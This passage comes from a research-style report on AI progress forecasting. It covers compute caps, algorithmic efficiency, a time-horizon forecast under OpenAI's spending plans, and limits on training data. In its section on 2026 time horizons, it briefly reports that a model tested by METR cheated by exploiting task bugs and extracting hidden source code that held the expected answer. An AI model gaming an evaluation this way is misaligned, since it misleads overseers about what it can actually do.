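where T is training compute. If T is 100 and A is already 100, raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until someone trains a larger model. They say the study shows "conclusively" that efficiency doesn't simply multiply compute. That seems too strong. Gundlach and colleagues trained no model with more than 29 million weights, and they extended the results across roughly five orders of magnitude of compute. When Epoch AI discussed the work in February 2026, the extrapolated gain was over 20,000x at 10^23 FLOP. The revised total is much smaller, and only part of the drop comes from using a lower compute level. Nobody has tuned LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers either, so some of the gap may reflect neglect of the older design.

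Ho and colleagues tested versions of their model in which the benefit of scale changes over time. These fitted the historical data almost as well as the version they chose, so the original data isn't enough to choose between them.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports similar conclusions from a University of Chicago team. The team sorted past innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help small models little or harm them. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a 3.5x gain on a model with 165 million weights. The transformer, by contrast, gives a 10x to 50x gain at large scale. Josephson suggests compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 percent of the total gain.

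This support is only partly independent. The team tested a single model size and relied on earlier papers to judge the effects at other sizes. Nearly all the compute-dependent innovations it found were the transformer and its derivatives, which also dominate the results of Gundlach and colleagues. Both studies therefore depend heavily on one invention, and the next important one may behave differently. Capabilities also improved in the year before Ho's 2026 guide without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that improvement more easily than scale does.

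### What past innovations cost to develop

An innovation that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) studied 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

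The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing speed of one H100. A quarter of the innovations used almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic and could be checked without a full training run, though some of these needed many chips at once. Barnett estimates that a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at the speed of eight H100s, would still have allowed about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states.

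Josephson expects hardware controls to slow progress, because researchers need large runs to find and confirm the most valuable ideas. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that looked good at small scale but failed at large scale. Tom Davidson argues that scientists can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer of the world's training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading developer now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s.

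The transformer fits Barnett's side of this dispute better. Its estimated advantage at 2017 compute levels was already about 77x, so its inventors didn't need a frontier training run to notice it. Training models on human feedback or training them to reason step by step is a better example for Josephson, since either would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2.

Barnett's figures understate the compute that researchers actually used, because they leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of closed laboratories. He also notes a bias the other way, since researchers with limited compute would have found ways to test their ideas with less. More fundamentally, the count gives every innovation equal weight. If a handful of ideas produce most of the gains, a cap that blocks half the innovations might block almost none of the progress or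 nearly all of it.

The compute used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation has also been rising, by about 2.5x a year among innovations that used a significant amount. If that growth continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks that compute caps at that level could slow progress. But researchers may have used more compute because they had more, in which case a cap would lead them to use compute more sparingly before it stopped their work.

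### What DeepSeek-V3 adds

DeepSeek developed its V3 model while American export controls restricted its access to the best chips. The final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released about five months earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, or 11 times as many.

This is good evidence that a developer short of chips can train a strong model with far less compute than a richer rival used. It doesn't measure algorithmic progress over those five months, because even progress of 10x a year would yield only a 2.6-fold gain in that time. Most of the difference must come from how the two companies designed and trained their models. For example, DeepSeek used a mixture of experts, while Meta used the whole network for every piece of text.

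DeepSeek's success doesn't show that algorithms can advance without compute either. According to Josephson, the innovations that helped the company most are compute-dependent and work best at scale. Its final training run would have used 2,000 chips continuously for 58 days, and the published chip-hours exclude earlier experiments. The company developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, and some developers of the other 12 may have had plenty of compute.

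### Who could limit research directly

A developer can stop publishing its methods, and a government could order it to. Secrecy would mainly affect how fast ideas spread. A follower like DeepSeek would have to rediscover what it now reads, so the gap between leading and trailing developers would probably grow. The leaders would lose something too, since they also use other people's published work. But the company that made a discovery would still have the same researchers and chips, and methods already published, such as the transformer, would remain available to everyone.

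Security against theft also affects followers. A company can guard its code and restrict access to its results, but an algorithmic idea may take only a few sentences to explain, and an employee who leaves for a rival can carry it in her head. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms as hard to keep from others. Secrecy and security could slow the catch-up that MIRI measures while leaving progress at the frontier almost unchanged.

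Governments can influence the number of researchers through immigration rules and funding, and companies can do so through hiring. A single cut has a small effect. Under the OpenAI estimates above, removing a tenth of all research staff would delay efficiency gains by about three weeks if the remaining staff kept growing at the old rate. A lasting halt to hiring would have a larger effect, unless AI systems took over the work. Researchers who lose a job in one country may find one in another.

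Barnett describes two kinds of compute cap that would apply to research as well as to final training runs. One gives each developer or researcher a budget of operations, for example 10^21 FLOP a month, enforced by allocating cloud compute centrally or by counters built into chips. The other limits the combined speed of the hardware anyone may own, for example to that of five H100s, with a central register of chips and a way to verify their locations.

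The main difficulty is that these limits are so low. At full speed, one H100 performs 10^21 operations in about 12 days. Inspectors would have to track individual chips in universities and ordinary businesses, including many that have nothing to do with frontier AI. A company could also divide its work among nominally separate owners. If the limits held, they would encourage low-compute methods, which would make it easier to build capable systems without exceeding them.

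Barnett accepts that limits on research would delay the benefits of AI along with the dangers, but thinks some delay is worthwhile. He argues that caps need support from other measures, such as legal rules. A law against efficiency research would be hard to write, because the same experiments that reduce training compute often make models cheaper to run or more reliable. It would also have to bind every country where researchers have a few good chips. A rule that covered only large training runs would be much easier to enforce. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would also hold back much of the gain from algorithms, even while researchers remained free to look for new ones.

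## What slower compute growth does to a capability forecast

If algorithmic progress depends on compute, a developer that buys fewer new chips slows both its training runs and its research. Whitfill and colleagues calculated how this would affect METR's time horizon and found that the slowdown in OpenAI's spending plans would delay some milestones by several years. OpenAI has since changed those plans.

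### From compute growth to horizon growth

Write Y for time horizon, C for training compute, E for experimental compute and A for algorithmic efficiency. The derivation starts from

Y = F(A × C)

where F is some smooth function. Whitfill and colleagues assume here that horizon depends only on effective compute. That leaves out the compute a model uses while working on a task, which OpenAI increased with its o1 and o3 models.

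With g for growth on a logarithmic scale, calculus gives

g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A)

Here ε is the elasticity of time horizon with respect to training compute, with methods held fixed.

The most disputed assumption enters when they explain g_A. They use Jones's research production equation, with experimental compute as the only input. After enough steady growth, efficiency follows

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

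Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers because, they argue, compute may be the main bottleneck in research, though they acknowledge that others dispute this. The assumption also rules out a self-sustaining acceleration in which AI researchers keep improving software on a fixed stock of chips.

They then assume that developers always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. Both uses therefore grow as fast as total research and development compute, R, and

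g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

The last ingredient is history. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons both grew at roughly constant rates. If g_Y and g_R are constant, ε must be constant too, which makes F a power law: each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues assume that this continues after 2025, and arrive at the rule they use for forecasting:

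future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

Halving compute growth therefore halves horizon growth. Forecasters can use this rule without knowing λ, β or ε, because the ratio of past growth rates already includes them. But a model with staff as the only research input could fit the same history. Under that model, if efficiency had grown about as fast as compute, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about a quarter.

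### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether F is a power law, using the same Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models as in their elasticity estimate. If it is, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in every model family.

They mostly inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama they also had direct results on METR's tasks, though they had measured these less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation left after accounting for those levels.

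The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, so the split of compute between model size and text was better for some than for others. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, and the R² rose to 0.949. Whitfill and colleagues cite the original formula, whose coefficients Besiroglu and colleagues found to be faulty, so the correction may contain some of the same error.

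They don't call the result decisive, because it covers only two families and some flattening remains. Other models with a constant elasticity would also pass the test. The 30 points include the same models scored on several benchmarks, so they provide less evidence than 30 independent observations would. Neither the test nor the controlled runs of Hoffmann and colleagues can show whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress.

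### The forecast under OpenAI's 2025 plan

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projection to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards, and that computing power per dollar would improve at its 2018–2025 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its previous pace until about 2028 and then slows.

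If the old trend continued, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2029. METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives a similar date. Its simple extrapolation starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and adds about eight doublings of 218 days each, which puts the date 4.8 years after o1's release. Under OpenAI's plan, the date moves to 2033, and the one-month horizon at 80 percent reliability arrives seven years later than the trend implies.

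Shorter horizons are delayed less. A one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability arrives only about two years late, because developers make more of the progress towards it before compute growth slows. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose R&D compute triples every year until the start of 2028, then grows at a third of that rate on the log scale, or 1.44x a year. Progress that used to take one year now takes three, so each year of progress still needed at the start of 2028 adds two years of delay.

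| Arrival on the old trend | Arrival with the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | Start of 2028 | None |
| Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 | 2 years |
| Start of 2030 | Start of 2034 | 4 years |
| Start of 2031 | Start of 2037 | 6 years |

Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer horizon. At any date, the 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon, so more of its rise to one month takes place after the slowdown.

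The delays are longer still if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data may indicate. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allowed for this, the R² rose only from 0.949 to 0.972, but the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven. The straight line and the curve fit the data almost equally well, so the forecast delays are much less certain than the high R² suggests.

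### Relaxing the assumptions

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, L, with a share α of research input:

g_A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × g_E + α × g_L]

If staff grows 1.6x a year and α and λ/β take the OpenAI estimates given earlier, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent rather than 50 percent. The difference is small partly because training compute still raises the horizon directly, regardless of who does the research.

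That calculation may assume too little staff growth, since Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold growth a year. If R&D compute had been growing 3.3x a year, the same formula would give a cut of 39 percent with staff doubling each year and 35 percent with staff tripling. But the same investors fund both chips and researchers, so hiring could slow too. If it slowed as much as compute, the cut would return to 50 percent.

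The fixed split between training and experiments matters more than it first appears. Without it, the formula for horizon growth gains an extra term,

ε × (s_E − (λ/β) × s_C) × (g_C − g_E)

where s_E and s_C are the shares of R&D compute that go to experiments and training. The term vanishes if either bracket is zero, and Whitfill and colleagues find both conditions plausible. But if experiments take 90 percent, as one estimate suggests they did at OpenAI in 2024, the first bracket is about 0.8. The simple rule then works only if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

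A developer short of chips could deliberately shift compute from experiments to training. If it raised the training share from 10 to 20 percent without buying more compute, training compute would double and experimental compute would fall by 11 percent. Under the model's equations, effective compute would eventually be about 1.8 times what it would have been without the shift. The developer can't repeat this gain for long, but the gain could offset part of a slowdown in compute growth.

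There is little evidence on how developers split compute between training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that final runs took about 12 percent of R&D compute at MiniMax, a Chinese developer, excluding its Hailuo models. That is close to OpenAI's share, but we can't tell from either figure how the split changes over time. Researchers also use a fast-growing amount of compute to run AI coding agents, which fits neither category in this model.

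Whitfill and colleagues also assume that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately when compute slows. They argue that this makes little difference because the adjustment takes only months when compute is growing fast. But it takes longer when compute grows slowly, since researchers keep benefiting for a while from the experiments they can already run. In the invented example, a milestone due at the start of 2030 arrives four years late if algorithmic progress adjusts immediately. If progress follows the research equation instead, the delay is about 2.7 years with λ and β both equal to 1, and about two years with both at 0.5. Developers also need time to train and release new models, which pushes dates later.

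### When AI systems do the research

If AI systems can replace researchers, research labour can keep growing after a company stops hiring. METR's original paper predicted that limits on compute would slow horizon growth "somewhat", and that extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. METR's researchers also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours.

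A METR study of Anthropic suggests that this automation has begun. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (November 2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a range of roughly 1.3x to 3x the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research, though Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish notes that METR found AI unable to make the most important contributions to training on its own.

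Under the compute-only rule, progress could double in speed only if compute growth also doubled on the log scale. Anthropic's compute spending doesn't appear to have accelerated that much. Its spending on training, research and internal use rose from at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 to at least $5.93 billion a year later, according to estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). That is about fivefold growth, which on the log scale is only about 15 percent faster than the fourfold a year at which Anthropic's total compute spending has been growing.

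This is evidence against treating compute as the only research input, but it is hard to check because Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on what drives the speed-up, and dollars are an imperfect measure of compute. Compute still matters, because AI systems that do research also run on chips. A compute cap would limit how many of them can run only if it covered internal inference, not just training runs.

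### Time horizons in 2026

The slowdown is forecast to begin around 2028, so results from 2026 can't confirm or refute it, but they can be used to test the proportional rule. Horizons appear to be growing much faster than that rule predicts.

In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to a press account of the results, relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish doubles every 3.6 months. Whitfill and colleagues had started from a doubling time of seven months.

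A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3x a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about 10x. In the OpenAI data of Whitfill and colleagues, compute and horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. If that relationship held, the faster pace would require compute to grow about 10x a year too. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts spending growth at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Better algorithms, AI research labour or more compute at run time could explain the gap.

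Some of the gap may also come from measurement. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. It has since added much longer tasks, but has had to estimate how long people take to complete some of them. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result also depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking a task's rules. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

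Time horizons measured on test tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that AI could finish 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Faisal likewise reports that no model met METR's standard on work that relies heavily on judgement.

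If the reported numbers are right, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away and could arrive around the middle of 2027. The slowdown would then come too late to delay it, but could still delay longer horizons and higher reliability.

### OpenAI's changing plans

The forecast's compute path was OpenAI's financial plan, and OpenAI had already revised its financial projections sharply in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025) reports that the company's expected cash burn for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $47 billion between the first and third quarters. The plan was out of date again by November, when Whitfill and colleagues published their forecast, because it predated OpenAI's most recent computing deals (Fortune, 2025). Those deals included agreements worth $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon, according to another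 Fortune report.

The increases continued in 2026. OODA Loop (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had raised its projected spending on computing power through 2030 from about $600 billion to about $750 billion. Muppidi and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* reported another forecast, which put the cost of running and training AI at $665 billion. Training accounts for nearly $440 billion of that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, so the total overstates what OpenAI plans to spend on R&D.

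A larger compute budget doesn't necessarily change the forecast much, because Whitfill and colleagues' rule uses the growth rate. If OpenAI spent 25 percent more in every year of its plan, compute would still grow at the same rate. Milestones would arrive about two months earlier if compute were tripling annually, or about seven months earlier if it were growing only 1.44x a year.

The timing of spending matters more. According to a press report quoted in Instapundit's *HEY, BIG SPENDER*, a blog post and so a weak source, OpenAI's research compute costs would rise from just over $25 billion in 2026 to $121 billion in 2028, increase slightly in 2029 and fall in 2030. Spending would more than double each year until 2028, after which compute would grow mainly because chips get cheaper. Whitfill and colleagues extend the 2029–2030 growth rate into the following decade, so under this plan, one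 year of lower spending would slow the growth they forecast throughout the 2030s.

OpenAI also aims to become cash-flow positive in 2030, which gives it a reason to show investors lower research spending that year. The planned slowdown may therefore reflect a financial target that OpenAI could drop if further spending looked profitable.

Spending growth can also differ from growth in compute. In 2026, spot prices for computing power rose to more than 40 percent above their February low, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. A company that tripled its spending while paying 40 percent more for the same compute would get only 2.1 times as much. Most compute contracts are longer-term, so the average effect is probably smaller. But Anthropic, which usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much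 higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

OpenAI's compute growth looks likely to slow only a little over the next year or so. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, roughly triple the previous year. If its data-centre capacity reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, it will have grown 2.5x a year since 2025, compared with 3x a year in 2023–2025, according to an earlier Epoch AI analysis. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has also been growing about 2.5x a year. To grow faster than that for long, the leading developers would have to take an ever larger share of the supply.

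Money may limit some developers before others. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier compute growth. OpenAI, however, sought $30 billion from investors in autumn 2026, lowered the target to $20 billion and raised less than $15 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026). Its compute plans could therefore shrink as well as grow.

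Developers that order too much compute risk bankruptcy. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026), Amodei explains that his company would go bankrupt if he ordered $1 trillion of compute to start at the end of 2027 and revenue reached only $800 billion. Misjudging revenue growth by one year could be enough to cause this. He therefore buys less compute than he would if he were sure that very capable AI would arrive on time and pay off quickly.

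Whitfill and colleagues treated OpenAI's compute path as given, but it was a business decision based on expected revenue, available funding and expected AI progress, and OpenAI changed it within months. Forecasters who use a company's plan should therefore also run the model with spending that levels off earlier and with spending that keeps growing after 2028. The difference between those runs would show how much of the forecast delay depends on a choice that managers and investors have yet to make.

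## What law and developers can control about training data

A developer can decide how many chips to buy, but most of the text it trains on already exists and belongs to other people. Forecasters use "data" to mean three things. The first is the stock of human text, which is everything people have written and made public. The second is usable text, the part of that stock that a developer can collect and lawfully train on. The third is data made to order, which includes synthetic text generated by AI models, examples written or graded by paid experts, and reinforcement learning environments, in which a model trains on tasks and software checks the results.

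Almost nobody can set the total stock of human-written text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Will we run out of data?* that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is roughly the size of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets. Legislators, courts and websites can change how much of the stock is usable, and developers decide how much data to order.

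### Data in forecasting models

Most forecasting models have no separate variable for data, so they can't be used to test a rule about it. In *GATE*, Epoch AI lists this omission as a limitation that could make the model's automation timelines too short, especially for tasks that AI can learn only from physical experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include data in one version of their model as an input that could limit capability, but they have no estimate of how much it does. They suggest that developers publish what they spend on data, or that researchers piece together an estimate from suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

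Better methods could prevent a shortage by helping models learn more from the same text, and Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues in support of this view. In the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, each token counts for more every year, so losing half the text sets a developer back by the time data efficiency takes to double. Compute efficiency doubles about every eight months, so the delay would be about that long if the whole gain came from better use of text.

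Villalobos and colleagues, including Ho, wrote in 2024 that they didn't know precisely what fraction of the gain comes from doing more with less text data. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that, for image recognition, compute-saving innovations explained 4 to 11 times as much of the variation in performance as data-saving ones.

Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web text and expensive examples for the later stages of training. If he is right, a rule that stopped developers from improving their data would slow algorithmic progress, which most forecasting models treat as independent of data policy.

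### When public text runs out

To estimate the stock, Villalobos and colleagues started from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes. After allowing for uncertainty in each number, they put the indexed web at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

They then adjusted for quality and repeated use. Only 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, but a developer can train on the same text several times, which they count as equivalent to having up to five times as much text. With both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4x a year. On that trend, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with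 a median of 2028. If developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, the stock would run out about a year earlier.

The first version of the forecast, from 2022, had high-quality text running out before 2026. The date moved later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web text can work better than curated sources and that models keep learning from repeated text. Training sets have since grown about as forecast. In April 2025, Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, 2.4 times what Meta had reported for Llama 3 a year earlier. At that pace, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. The comparison is rough, because Qwen3's total includes synthetic text and the leading American developers rarely publish their totals.

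If people wrote text faster, developers would run out of it only slightly later. According to Villalobos and colleagues, if the stock of text grew 20 percent a year, after a decade it would be about 2.5 times larger than if it grew 10 percent a year. Developers' use of text grows by that factor in roughly one year.

### Copyright and privacy law

American copyright law lets people copy a work without permission if the copying counts as fair use. In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied that rule to AI training on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that the training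 harmed the market for their books. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances.

Alsup's ruling affects the price of books more than their availability, since a developer can still buy a copy, scan it and train on it. Even the settlement came to only about 15 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Chhabria's reasoning could restrict developers more if other courts adopt it, because developers would have to license each work or do without it. Nobody appears to have measured how either ruling changed the text developers use or the performance of their models.

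European privacy law gives people a right to object when companies use their personal data. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users who had not objected. Private messages would be much harder to use. Villalobos and colleagues call training on them a grave violation of privacy and expect it would face legal challenges.

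No one seems to have measured how much privacy law reduces model performance, but estimates of the stock of text put a rough upper limit on the effect. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. If developers could use all of this text, they would run out only about a year and a half later than they otherwise would. In practice they would gain less, because the text is lower in quality and split among rival companies.

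### The European opt-out and crawler rules

Since 2019, EU copyright law has let companies mine any text they can lawfully access, unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these opt-outs. An opt-out is usually a line in robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask particular crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to stay away.

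Website restrictions spread quickly after OpenAI and Google gave their AI crawlers separate names in 2023. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the share of tokens in three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, that came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation.

| Tokens under a full robots.txt block | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
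| All sites | about 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | nearly 45% |

Terms of service restricted far more tokens than robots.txt did, 45 to 55 percent, but most crawlers ignore them. The robots.txt figures overstate what any one developer loses because they count a site as restricted even if it blocks only OpenAI. Among the largest sites in C4, those that blocked OpenAI held 26 percent of the tokens, while those that blocked Meta held 4 percent.

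Later studies count sites instead of tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) that 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler in August and September 2025, and 9.5 percent blocked Common Crawl's. For *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in five EU countries in October 2026 and found that the share that opted out ranged from 0.7 percent in Germany to 3.8 percent in the Czech Republic. Lawenda's lists consist mostly of small sites, which rarely opt out, so these lower figures don't mean that restrictions have eased. The lists also come from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block it, and in Slovakia they missed about a third of the opt-outs.

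Who sets the opt-outs varies by country. On the Czech and Slovak lists, shop and hosting platforms had set 71 to 78 percent of them by default. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, platform defaults accounted for only 15 to 20 percent, and 42 to 58 percent came from files written for a single site. Where a platform switches the opt-out on for its customers, 60 to 95 percent of its sites have it, compared with at most 2.1 percent where owners must switch it on themselves. If a few platforms run many of a country's sites, a government that wanted to change how much text is available would therefore probably achieve more by regulating those platforms' defaults than by informing site owners.

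An opt-out can fail to keep text out of training. Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file on the day it collects a page, so older copies stay in its archive after the site opts out. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open model, dealt with this by applying current blocks to text from earlier years, which removed a larger share of the English text than of the text in other languages. Some crawlers also ignore the file. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stronger protocol, reports that in August 2025 the internet company Cloudflare caught the AI search company Perplexity fetching pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler.

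A site that blocks AI training may also disappear from search results, because more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare could classify come from bots that serve several purposes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found news outlets that block all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose owner has a licence. In such cases, opting out helps the publisher sell its text, and the developer that pays can still train on it.

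### What obeying the opt-outs costs a model

The best evidence comes from *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025). They took FineWeb-Edu, a large set of educational web text, and removed every site that blocked a major AI crawler in January 2025, which cut the number of tokens by 8 percent. They then trained two models with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, one from the full set and the other from the reduced set.

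On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full set averaged 42.5 percent and the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8 percent, a difference easily small enough to be due to chance. Fan and colleagues then also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, and a model trained on the rest averaged 42.6 percent. One reason the scores barely changed is that other sites republish the news. The share of documents containing a long passage from the *New York Times* fell only from 0.35 to 0.27 percent after the opt-outs. Models trained on the reduced set were worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at rejecting false claims written to mislead them.

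Medicine was the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues took a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without text from medical publishers that had opted out. The model scored 63.0 percent on questions from biomedical research papers with that text and 61.4 percent without it. A model with much less prior training showed no gain in the same test. Specialist text may matter more once a model has learned what it can from ordinary web text, but the evidence is weak because each result comes from a single run.

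Both models in the main comparison trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measured the effect of a different mix of text rather than less text. The models were also much smaller than frontier models, and Fan and colleagues leave open whether the gap grows with model size.

### Removing tokens in a scaling law

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues can estimate the effect of a shortage. With the coefficients that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, Chinchilla's limited size adds 0.081 to its loss, and its limited text, 1.4 trillion tokens, adds 0.075. If a developer loses a share s of the text, the part due to limited text becomes

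0.075 × (1 − s)^(−0.366)

For s = 0.08, the share that Fan and colleagues removed, this rises by 3.1 percent, which adds 0.002 to the loss.

Training the same model on less text takes less compute. A developer can use the leftover compute to train a larger model, which offsets part of the damage from having less data. The table covers both keeping the model the same size and enlarging it. It expresses the damage as a delay, which is the time algorithmic progress of 3x a year would take to make up for it.

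| Text removed | Added loss, same model | Delay | Added loss, larger model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.002 | 4 weeks | almost 0 | almost none |
| 25% | 0.008 | 3 months | 0.001 | 1 week |
| 45% | 0.018 | 7 months | 0.003 | 5 weeks |
| 90% | 0.099 | 2.5 years | 0.054 | 1.5 years |

A larger model costs more to run, so developers wouldn't choose this response freely. Still, even a strictly enforced ban on the 45 percent of C4 that terms of service restrict would delay a developer in Chinchilla's position by only weeks or months. There might be no delay, because the formula applies only when a developer has no other text to use. Chinchilla trained on about one percent of the text in Common Crawl, so its developers could have replaced the lost tokens. Villalobos and colleagues also cite experiments in which repeating text and adding computer code made up for a cut of as much as 75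 percent in training data.

The formula may still understate the harm of losing scarce, high-quality text, because it treats all tokens as equal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one percent of a training set is about medicine and a rule removes nine tenths of that text. The whole set shrinks by only 0.9 percent, so the average loss hardly changes. But if the formula held for medicine alone, the part of the medical loss due to limited text would be 2.3 times as large. The true effect is probably smaller, since a model also learns about medicine from other text, but either way it would barely show in the average loss.

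Quality has a similar effect. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues describe, a model did best when trained on only the top tenth of its web text. A rule that removed 5 percent of all web text could therefore remove half of the text developers most want. Higher-quality sources do tend to opt out more. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9 percent of misinformation sites.

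### Data made to order

A developer that loses scarce text can try to replace it with text generated by models. Models can produce enough of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is three times the size of Llama 3's training set. But such text may not teach a model anything new. When researchers repeatedly trained models on model output, the results became more uniform and less realistic, although mixing in human text reduced the problem.

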